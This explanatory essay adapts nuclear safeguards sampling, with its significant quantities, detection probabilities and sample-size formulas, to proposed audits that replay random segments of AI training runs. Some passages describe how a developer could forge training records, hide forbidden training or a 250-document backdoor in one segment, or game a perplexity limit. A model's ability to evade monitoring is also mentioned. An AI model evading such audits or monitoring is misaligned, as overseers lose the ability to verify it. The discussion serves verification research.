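# Nuclear safeguards sampling as a template for auditing AI training runs

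## What nuclear inspectors and training auditors each have to check

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, verifies that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. IAEA inspectors cannot measure every container of uranium and plutonium, so they measure a random sample, large enough to give a chosen probability of catching the loss of a chosen amount. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed auditing the training of large AI models in a similar way. The developer would keep a detailed record of the training, and an outside party would recompute randomly drawn pieces of it and compare the results. In both settings an operator declares what it holds or has done, and an inspector checks the declaration. (Papers on AI often call the two prover and verifier.)

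### What a state declares

The duty to declare comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

Most of these agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It covers all uranium, thorium and plutonium in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. It excludes mines and ore mills, and full accounting begins once the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The state sends an initial report on all the material it has within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity,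 location and layout, the route the material takes, and how the operator will account for the material. For a new plant, the IAEA must receive this information before any nuclear material arrives at the plant. The state then reports regularly on changes in the stock and on the result of each stocktaking, again with 30-day deadlines.

The model text also limits the IAEA, which may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial secrets. A state that regards a design document as especially sensitive can have inspectors read it on the state's premises. AI developers have the same worry about their data and weights, and the proposals for training audits include a similar arrangement.

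The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, have voluntary safeguards agreements under which each state offers a list of eligible facilities and the IAEA selects from it (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The two countries that lead in AI have therefore never had comprehensive safeguards applied on their own territory, though researchers now propose that system as a model for them.

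### Accounts, items and samples

The operator divides a facility into material balance areas, which are zones with boundaries clear enough that the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or remains. For each zone, the operator keeps accounting records that list every change to the stock and the identity, composition and weight of every batch of material. The operator also keeps operating records, which describe how the facility ran. A reactor's operating records, for example, give its heat output over a period and the position of each fuel element, and from these the operator can calculate how much plutonium the reactor has made.

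The book inventory is the amount that should be there, calculated by taking the amount at the last stocktaking, adding later receipts and subtracting later shipments. The operator periodically takes a physical inventory to establish what is there. IAEA inspectors visit during or soon after this stocktaking and work from the operator's list of items.

An item is the unit that the inspector selects, such as a drum of uranium oxide powder or a fuel assembly. Inspectors sort items into strata, which are groups of items that are alike in physical form and chemical composition and whose declared values rest on the same accounting method, so that one sampling plan and one set of instruments can serve the whole group. A defect is a statistically significant difference between the amount in the operator's records and the amount that the inspector measures. The difference must be statistically significant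 because no two measurements of the same drum agree exactly. Defects range from a container that the operator has emptied to one from which it has removed a few per cent of the material, and detecting the small ones takes far better instruments.

Good measurements are expensive. The most precise kind is destructive analysis, in which the inspector weighs the item, takes a representative sample and usually ships it to a laboratory, where chemists may dissolve it in acid before measuring its uranium or plutonium content. The IAEA has modest capacity for this work. In 2025 it conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The model agreement lists random sampling among the ways to keep safeguards affordable.

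Random sampling is more likely to catch a large diversion than a small one. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and the operator has emptied 10 of them. An inspector who measures 20 drums at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty drum. If the operator has emptied only one, the chance falls to 20%. Sampling can still work because a cheat who wants a useful amount of material has to take it from many containers and cannot know in advance which ones the inspector will measure. The IAEA therefore aims for credible assurance rather than certainty, and tries to deter states through the risk of early detection.

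### The three objectives

For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA pursues three generic objectives:

- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared facilities;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared facilities;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

Sampling drums from a list helps inspectors detect diverted material, but it does much less for their other two objectives. An operator could put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, irradiate it, and remove it with plutonium inside, while every drum on the list stayed full. A secret plant has no list to sample from. Safeguards specialists distinguish correctness (is the declaration true?) from completeness (does it contain everything it should?). Randomly sampling declared items tests correctness. The IAEA relies on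 other tools to check completeness, including the wider information and access that states grant if they accept a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits AI verification in the same way, into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Like the IAEA, it divides undeclared uses into hidden work in known data centres and work in hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips.

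### What a training run leaves behind

Current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in steps. In each step, the chips take a small batch of data, calculate how far the model's output is from the target, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the result depends on the order of the data as well as its content. It also depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as how much each step shifts the weights.

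Developers save checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the weights at that point and the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics that many training methods use to calculate the next adjustment to the weights.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using records of a training run as its accounts, and explicitly compared this to the IAEA's work. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator runs them. Similarly, the same data centre hardware can train a beneficial model or a dangerous one, depending on the code and data. Under Shavit's scheme, the operator keeps a training record, which Shavit calls a transcript. It contains the settings, including the random seed that fixes the starting weights, the data batches in order, and the series of checkpoints. The inspector at first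 receives only hashes of these files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The operator therefore commits to one version of the record before learning which parts the inspector will examine.

A segment is the stretch of training steps between two committed checkpoints. To replay a segment of *k* steps, the inspector loads the starting checkpoint *W*ᵢ, runs the declared steps on the declared batches, and obtains an end state *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The inspector then compares it with the end checkpoint *W*ᵢ₊ₖ in the record and accepts the segment if

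‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The right side, ε, is the tolerance, the largest distance that the inspector accepts as honest. Shavit takes this test from Jia and colleagues, who designed it so that developers could prove ownership of a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. A cheat in an audit is also better equipped than one in an ownership dispute, because the operator knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than on the training itself.

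Why not rerun the whole thing? Shavit gives four reasons:

- the operator will not want to reveal its data, settings and weights;
- a full rerun costs as much computing as the original;
- small hardware effects make two honest runs drift apart;
- an operator might construct a false record that leads to the same final weights.

Sampling only reduces how much of a training run must be replayed. To protect confidentiality, Shavit proposes that the operator supply the real files for replay on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The tolerance allows for drift between the replay and the original run. Forgery remains an open research problem.

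Checking only a sample of segments can still take a lot of computing. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 has 100 segments. If 10 are false and every replay of a false segment exposes it, replaying 20 segments gives a 90% chance of catching at least one, as in the drum example. Those replays use a fifth as much computing as the original run. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. More frequent checkpoints shorten each replay, but a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and the operator has to store all of them until the inspector is done.

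A successful replay shows that part of the training record is accurate, but not that the run complied with any rule. The inspector still has to read the record and check, for instance, how much computing the run used in total, whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, or how the finished model performs on agreed tests. An accurate training record can still describe a forbidden run, whereas in nuclear safeguards, plutonium missing from a declared store is itself cause for alarm.

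### Who wants such audits, and what exists

Shavit has in mind both governments overseeing companies at home and states checking each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Most later work concentrates on agreements between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat replay as one part of a larger argument. A data centre would register what its chips did, the inspector would rerun some of the declared work, and the operator would show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a large secret run. Baker and colleagues likewise list partial re-execution as one option alongside security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programmes.

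All of these are proposals. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and judge that the vast majority of the mechanisms they review still need years of research. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

In early December 2026, the US administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December. The announced job of these auditors is to monitor the safety of models, which is a different task from recomputing a training record. California, New York and Illinois have also passed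 laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The proposed correspondence

Set side by side, the parts of the two systems match up as follows.

| Nuclear safeguards | Training audit | Where the match could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Container of nuclear material | Segment between two checkpoints | A container can lose no more than it holds. It is less clear what limits the falsification in one segment. |
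| Operator's accounting and operating records | Training record: settings, data order, checkpoints | The record may not describe everything that the chips did. |
| Measurement of the container | Replay of the segment | Honest replays differ from the original, and not necessarily in the way that instrument readings scatter. |
| Diverted material | Falsified or omitted training | Omitted training leaves no segment on the list for the inspector to draw. |

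Later sections test all four rows. The match between container and segment affects how large a violation the sample has to catch, and therefore every sample-size calculation. The match between the two kinds of records depends on whether an inspector can tie the list of segments to real chips. Shavit proposes doing this by physically inspecting randomly chosen chips. The other two rows look the least secure, because a tolerance wide enough for honest drift may also let small falsifications through, and even an exact replay cannot reveal a run on undeclared chips.

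## How large a violation the sample must catch, and how surely

Before an inspector can calculate how many drums to measure, the IAEA has to choose two numbers. The goal amount is the size of loss that the sample should detect. The detection probability is the chance of detecting the loss if the operator has taken that much. Neither number can be derived from statistics, because the goal amount depends on what a cheat could do with the missing material, and the detection probability depends on how much risk would deter a cheat and how many measurements the IAEA has the resources to make.

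### Significant quantities

The goal amount is usually one significant quantity. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of making an explosive device, and uses these figures:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
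| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 t |

Weapon-makers can use the first three materials directly. The others need enrichment or irradiation first, so their figures are larger. For reactor fuel enriched to 4.5%, 75 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to about 1.7 tonnes of uranium.

The figures date from the 1970s, when a standing group of experts from member states recommended them to the IAEA. They allow for the material that a state would unavoidably lose during conversion and manufacture. The IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

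Cochran and Paine (1995) argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* that the figures are too high. They were writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, which called the figures "Technically Incorrect" in a later paper. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. A fission bomb with a yield of 1 to 20 kilotons takes 1 to 8 kg, depending mainly on the skill of its designers, and the plutonium core of a modern thermonuclear warhead typically weighs 2 to 4 kg.

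The IAEA has kept its figures and defends them on the grounds that they allow for material lost in making a bomb. This defence works for a crude first bomb, because a state that diverts 8 kg and needs 6 kg in the core can lose a quarter of the material. It is weaker for a state with skilled designers who need only 3 kg, because that state would have to lose more than 60% of the material to need 8 kg.

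Lowering the goal amount would be expensive, however. Suppose each of the 100 drums in a store holds 0.8 kg of plutonium. To get 8 kg, the operator has to empty 10 drums, and 20 measurements have about a 90% chance of detecting this, as before. To get 3 kg, the operator has to empty only 4 drums, and the same 20 measurements have about a 60% chance of detecting it. If the goal amount were 1 kg, emptying 2 drums would be enough, and the inspector would have to measure 69 of the 100 drums for a 90% chance of detection. An agency with a fixed budget therefore has a reason to keep the current goal amount, regardless of its technical merits.

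### Why the IAEA accepts less than certainty

The IAEA has traditionally planned with three levels of detection probability: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). To check fresh reactor fuel, for example, inspectors might count all the items and then measure enough of them to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, meaning items missing all or most of their material.

Raising the chance of detection by the last few percentage points takes the most measurements. In the store with 10 empty drums out of 100, 3 measurements give at least a 20% chance of finding one, 7 give a 50% chance, 20 give 90% and 36 give 99%. Certainty takes 91, because the first 90 drums measured could all be full.

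A lower probability may still deter. Let *p* be the detection probability, *G* what a state gains from successful cheating and *L* what it loses if inspectors expose it. On average, cheating does not pay if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently *L*/*G* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a 90% chance of detection, the loss from exposure need only be a little more than a ninth of the gain from success to deter a violation. At 50% the loss must exceed the gain, and at 20% it must be more than four times the gain. Few governments can put numbers on *G* and *L*. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it grows with the ability to detect.

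An inspector also rarely relies on one check. Under the Safeguards Criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA based the amount of inspection on the type of facility and the type and quantity of material. It now draws up a plan for each state. For states with comprehensive agreements, analysts map the technically plausible routes to a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to follow one. A route might consist of diverting declared spent fuel, secretly reprocessing it at a declared plant and turning the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. The plan can then set a detection probability for a particular step. If each of the three steps carries an independent 50% risk of detection, the state has a one-in-eight chance of completing the route undetected.

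### Conversion times and the frequency of inspection

Detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium is of limited use once the plutonium is in a weapon. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal components of a bomb, and uses these estimates, called conversion times, to help decide how often inspectors visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional deadline for detection |
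|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. These assumptions fit a well-prepared state, which is odd because the plutonium figure fits a clumsy one. The deadlines are also a compromise, since a state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next one.

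An operator can take material all at once or gradually, and the IAEA plans for both. In an abrupt diversion, the operator removes a significant quantity, or a smaller amount that is a large fraction of the stock, in a single action. Inspectors look for this on visits between stocktakings. In a protracted diversion, the operator removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. Taking 8 kg of plutonium in a year requires only about 150 g a week. Inspectors can look for this kind of diversion by comparing the books with the measured stock at the end of the period.

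### Candidate goal amounts for a training run

An auditor of training runs likewise needs a figure for the smallest falsification that the sample must have a good chance of catching. It could be a number of computing operations, a share of the declared run, an amount of forbidden data or a change in some measure of the finished model. The choice depends on the rule the audit enforces.

A limit on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the closest match to kilograms of nuclear material. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The goal amount could be the number of operations beyond the declared total that would push a run past such a threshold. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objected that laws on frontier AI largely assume that capabilities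 come from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other methods.

The predicted stall in pretraining, the first stage of training, has not happened. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. But the objection that operations are a poor proxy for capability still holds, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Better bomb design likewise lets a state build a weapon with less plutonium, but the IAEA has not changed its figures for decades. Training methods are improving so quickly that a threshold based on operations would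 need regular revision.

The goal amount can be set as a share of the run, with a rule of thumb such as "catch any falsification of 10% or more". This is simple and keeps the auditing workload small as runs grow. In a run of 1,000 segments, detecting 100 false segments with 90% probability takes 22 replays, about 2% of the original computing. If the goal amount is instead a fixed number of operations, equal to 10 segments of this run, the same probability takes 205 replays, or about 20%. But a percentage rule lets the tolerated violation grow with the run. Even 1% of a run of 10²⁷ operations is 10²⁵, enough to reach the European threshold by itself. The IAEA keeps its goal amount for plutonium fixed at one significant quantity, 8 kg, whatever the size of the store.

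An agreement might ban training on certain material, such as instructions for making pathogens, and set the goal amount in documents or tokens (the word fragments that models process). The inspector could then search all the declared data by computer, which takes far less computing than retraining on it, and use replays to confirm that this data produced the declared weights. The goal amount is hard to choose because nobody has a table of the smallest dangerous amount of each kind of text.

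**The finished model.** OpenAI has proposed limiting a measure of the result. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a common yardstick for developers. It measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *T* tokens, the average loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e*ᴸ, so *L* is also known as log-perplexity. At *L* = 0.7 the perplexity is about 2, and the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

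*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they backed perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. The proposal therefore does not yet specify a goal amount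 or an inspector.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss had three drawbacks. The most basic is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

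Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit that covered only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

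Estimates from other developers' models support the first objection. Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

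Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing by characters instead would remove that distortion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that differences in training data also affect the scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how easy the measure is to game with the example that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger regime.

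Perplexity appeals to an inspector because a single test of the model, on text the developer has never seen, replaces a sample of segments. Replay would support this test by confirming that the tested model is the one that went on to reinforcement learning, not a deliberately weakened stand-in. But inspectors cannot derive a goal amount for sampling from a limit on perplexity, because they cannot divide that limit among segments. Loss falls quickly early in a run and slowly later, so a thousand steps at the start reduce it much more than a thousand at the end.

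### Whether violations add up

Sampling works for plutonium because kilograms taken from different drums add up. Ten drums with 0.8 kg each yield 8 kg, in any order and from any mix of stores. Every sample size depends on the smallest number of drums an operator must take from to divert the goal amount. Since no drum can lose more than it holds, the inspector can find that number by dividing the goal amount by the content of a drum.

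No comparable limit applies to how much one segment of training can change a model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may take more documents. Still, a run of 100,000 steps that processes 1,000 documents per step could fit all 250 into one step. An operator could put all the forbidden training into one segment out of 100, and an auditor would then have to replay 90 segments for a 90% chance of including it. By contrast, an operator who left 30 segments of ordinary web text out of the record might have changed little about what the model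 can do.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it shapes behaviour directly. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of separate task environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. An audit that sampled all segments at the same rate could easily miss a few faulty environments. An inspector could instead make reinforcement learning a separate stratum and replay far more of it, perhaps all, while sampling pretraining lightly. This would help only with violations the inspector can expect to find in that stratum.

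The objection is much weaker for rules on total computing. An operation counts the same whatever data it processes, and a chip can perform only so many per hour. To conceal a given number of operations, the operator must therefore falsify a minimum number of segments or chip-hours, just as a diverter must open a minimum number of drums. The IAEA's method carries over to such rules much better than to rules about content.

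One difference remains even here. Two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium supply one bomb, but two separate training runs of 5 × 10²⁵ operations do not simply combine into a model trained with 10²⁶. They add up in that sense only if the second run continues from the weights of the first. An auditor would therefore have to total the operations along each line of descent, including any earlier model that supplied the starting weights. (Shavit's threshold for how much computing a single chip may contribute belongs with the chip inspections in a later section.)

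### Timely detection when weights can be copied

Plutonium needs days or months of work before it can be used in a weapon, whereas a trained model is ready to use. If the model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy them in about 27 minutes, and nothing will be missing from the inventory because the original stays in place. Inspectors who discover a violation after the run can demand that the operator delete the model, but they cannot be sure they have found every copy.

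For a limit on training, the useful counterpart of conversion time is the time left before the run crosses the limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the run performs 10²⁴ a day, it has 100 days left at the start and 20 days left on day 80. Inspections have to become more frequent as the limit approaches, and each has to cover the latest segments. Waiting for the complete record before drawing a sample would save effort, but the run could cross the limit before anyone inspected it.

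Auditors would need to check compliance with a limit on perplexity more often than they would have a few years ago. According to Cotra and Denain, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's successive models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Developers would have taken 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 that Pachocki singles out at the old rate, but take less than seven weeks at the new one.

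Replay also takes time. Suppose the 100-day run is divided into one-day segments, and the inspector's trusted cluster has a tenth of the operator's computing power. Each replay takes 10 days, so a sample of 20 segments would take 200 days, twice as long as the run. To finish the replays within the 100 days, the inspector would need at least a fifth of the operator's computing power, and more than that to check the final segments before the run crosses the limit.

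## Sample size when each item simply passes or fails

Some checks on an item give a yes or no result. An inspector who examines the seal on a container, for example, either finds signs of tampering or does not. The IAEA calls this an attributes test. At the ponds where power stations keep spent reactor fuel, inspectors can check whether an object in the rack is spent fuel by looking down through the water with a device that detects the ultraviolet glow of irradiated fuel. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns et al., 2019) estimates that an experienced inspector needs three seconds per fuel assembly.

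A replay with a fixed tolerance is also an attributes test, because the inspector either accepts or rejects the segment. The inspector can calculate the sample size for such a test from the number of items in the stratum, the number a cheat would have to falsify, and the acceptable risk of missing the violation.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a stratum contains *N* items, the operator has falsified *D* of them, and the inspector measures *n* items drawn at random without putting any back. One falsified item in the sample is enough to expose the violation, so the inspector misses it only if all *n* items come from the *N* − *D* honest ones. The chance of this is

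β = C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Statisticians call the underlying distribution hypergeometric.

The expression is easier to handle when written in terms of the falsified items instead of the draws. The first falsified item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, all *n* sampled items lie among the other *N* − 1, so the next falsified item stays out with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1). Continuing through all *D* items gives

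β = (1 − *n*/*N*) × (1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) × … × (1 − *n*/(*N* − *D* + 1)).

No factor is larger than the first, so the product is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this upper limit equal to the acceptable risk β and solving for *n* gives the IAEA's basic formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up to a whole number.

The inspector finds *D* by dividing the goal amount *M* by the average content *x* of an item and rounding up. Because (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D* is never smaller than the true risk, an inspector who uses the formula may measure a few items too many but never too few. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, uses the same equation in the form 1 − *n*/*N* = β^(1/*D*), which means that the share of items the inspector can leave unmeasured is the *D*th root of the acceptable risk.

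The formula assumes that all items in the stratum hold the same amount of material, that an inspector who measures a falsified item always recognises it, and that the operator has falsified at least *D* items, the smallest number that could supply the goal amount. With perfect recognition, the detection probability equals the selection probability, and the operator's best plan is to falsify as few items as possible, since each further falsified item makes detection more likely. This no longer holds when instruments can miss a defect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes how IAEA planners then look for the worst case among all numbers of defects from *D* up to *N*.

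If an inspector finds nothing wrong in a sample with a 90% detection probability, the probability that the stock is complete also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place, so it is not necessarily 90%.

### Two hundred cans of plutonium

Take a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a goal amount of one significant quantity, 8 kg. The operator has to empty at least 8/2 = 4 cans, so *D* = 4. The IAEA's three traditional levels of detection probability then require these samples:

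| Detection probability | β | β^(1/4) | *N*(1 − β^(1/4)) | Cans to measure | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.946 | 10.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 31.8 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.562 | 87.5 | 88 | 87 |

The exact answers come from the full product. With 87 cans measured, the chance that all four empty cans escape is

113/200 × 112/199 × 111/198 × 110/197 = 0.0995,

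which is just below 0.1. With 86 cans it is 0.103, so 87 is the smallest sample that reaches 90%.

An operator who takes less than the goal amount still runs a considerable risk of detection. If the inspector measures 88 cans, the chance of detection is 83% when three cans are empty and 44% when one is. An operator who emptied one can would therefore have a 56% chance of escaping detection, but would gain only 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity.

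### Exact and approximate sample sizes

Measuring one can too many hardly matters here, and the error is small in other cases too. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, checked the formula as part of an IAEA review of its statistical methods. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample size was the same as the IAEA's figure or up to three items smaller. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive. Krieger, Aymanns and their colleagues examined a pond of 2,500 fuel assemblies, where the exact calculation reduced the number of measurements with the most sensitive instrument from 380 to 379, saving seven minutes out of about 53 hours of measuring.

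Inspectors without a computer had a closer approximation as early as the 1980s. In its technical manual on statistics, the IAEA (1982) gave

*n* ≈ ½(1 − β^(1/*D*))(2*N* − *D* + 1),

which yields 86.9 for the plutonium store and so rounds up to the correct 87. In its simpler formula, the manual left *M*/*x* unrounded, which made samples slightly larger. For 360 cans of 0.375 kg, a goal of 8 kg and a detection probability of 95%, the manual prescribed 48 measurements. Rounding *D* up from 21.3 to 22 reduces this to 46. The rounding is safe because 21 of these cans hold only 7.875 kg, so the operator needs a twenty-second.

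Other approximations are less safe. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, found that the ones auditors of nuclear material use in practice can give a sample that is too large, which wastes effort, or too small, which gives the auditor false confidence in the result. Wendelberger therefore published exact tables for stocks of up to 15,000 items, based on the US Department of Energy's sampling rules.

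The exact calculation is worth doing for training audits because a single replay can occupy a large cluster for days. In the earlier case of 100 false segments in 1,000, the IAEA's formula gives 23 replays, while the exact calculation gives 22. If each replay takes ten days, using the exact figure would save the inspector ten days of cluster time.

### Cans of different sizes

Unequal items can cause much larger errors than the approximation does. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, wrote that the assumption of equal weights is generally invalid to some extent. They calculated how differences in weight affect the detection probability, first for items that cluster around a few typical weights and then for a more general scatter, and derived adjusted sample sizes for a particular diversion strategy. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017),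 in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, modeled items whose contents vary at random and an operator that empties as few of them as it can. The number it must empty then varies too, so an inspector can calculate only a sampling plan's average detection probability.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 cans in the plutonium store hold 4.25 kg each and the other 180 hold 1.75 kg. The average is still 2 kg, so the inspector still measures 88 cans. But the operator can now get 8.5 kg from two large cans, and a random sample of 88 has only a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

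Putting the large cans in their own stratum solves this. For the 20 large cans, *D* = 2 and the formula gives 14 measurements; for the 180 small ones, *D* = 5 and it gives 67. These 81 measurements, seven fewer than before, give at least a 90% chance of detection whether the operator takes two large cans, five small ones, or one large and three small.

The IAEA manual derives this protection against mixed strategies as a general result. Suppose the inspector chooses the sample in each stratum as if the whole goal amount *M* were missing from that stratum alone. If the operator takes only *M*ₖ from stratum *k*, the chance of missing that part is about β^(*M*ₖ/*M*). The inspector fails only by missing every part, so the chances multiply, and because the parts add up to *M*, the product is again about β. The manual works through a uranium fuel plant with seven strata, a goal of 1,500 kg of uranium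 and an acceptable risk of 5%. Three ways of dividing the theft among the strata escape detection with probabilities of 4.3%, 4.4% and 4.9%.

Dividing a stock into strata also adds little to the sample size. Consider ten training runs of 1,000 segments each, where falsifying any ten segments would reach the goal amount. The formula gives 206 replays for each run, or 2,060 in total, compared with 2,057 if the inspector pools all 10,000 segments. An auditor can therefore treat separate runs, or stages of one run, as separate strata.

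Auditors can also make all segments the same size, which nuclear inspectors cannot do with cans. Developers often enlarge the batches or lengthen the texts as training proceeds, so a late step may use more computing than an early one. If the rule concerns total computing, the auditor can equalize the segments by requiring a checkpoint after a fixed number of operations rather than steps.

### Ten thousand segments

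Suppose the items are 10,000 equal training segments and β = 0.1. If a cheat has to falsify at least 100 segments to reach the goal amount, the inspector must replay 228, or 2.3% of the run. If falsifying 10 is enough, the inspector must replay 2,057, or 21%, and if one is enough, 9,000, or 90%. Whether operators would accept an audit can therefore depend on *D*.

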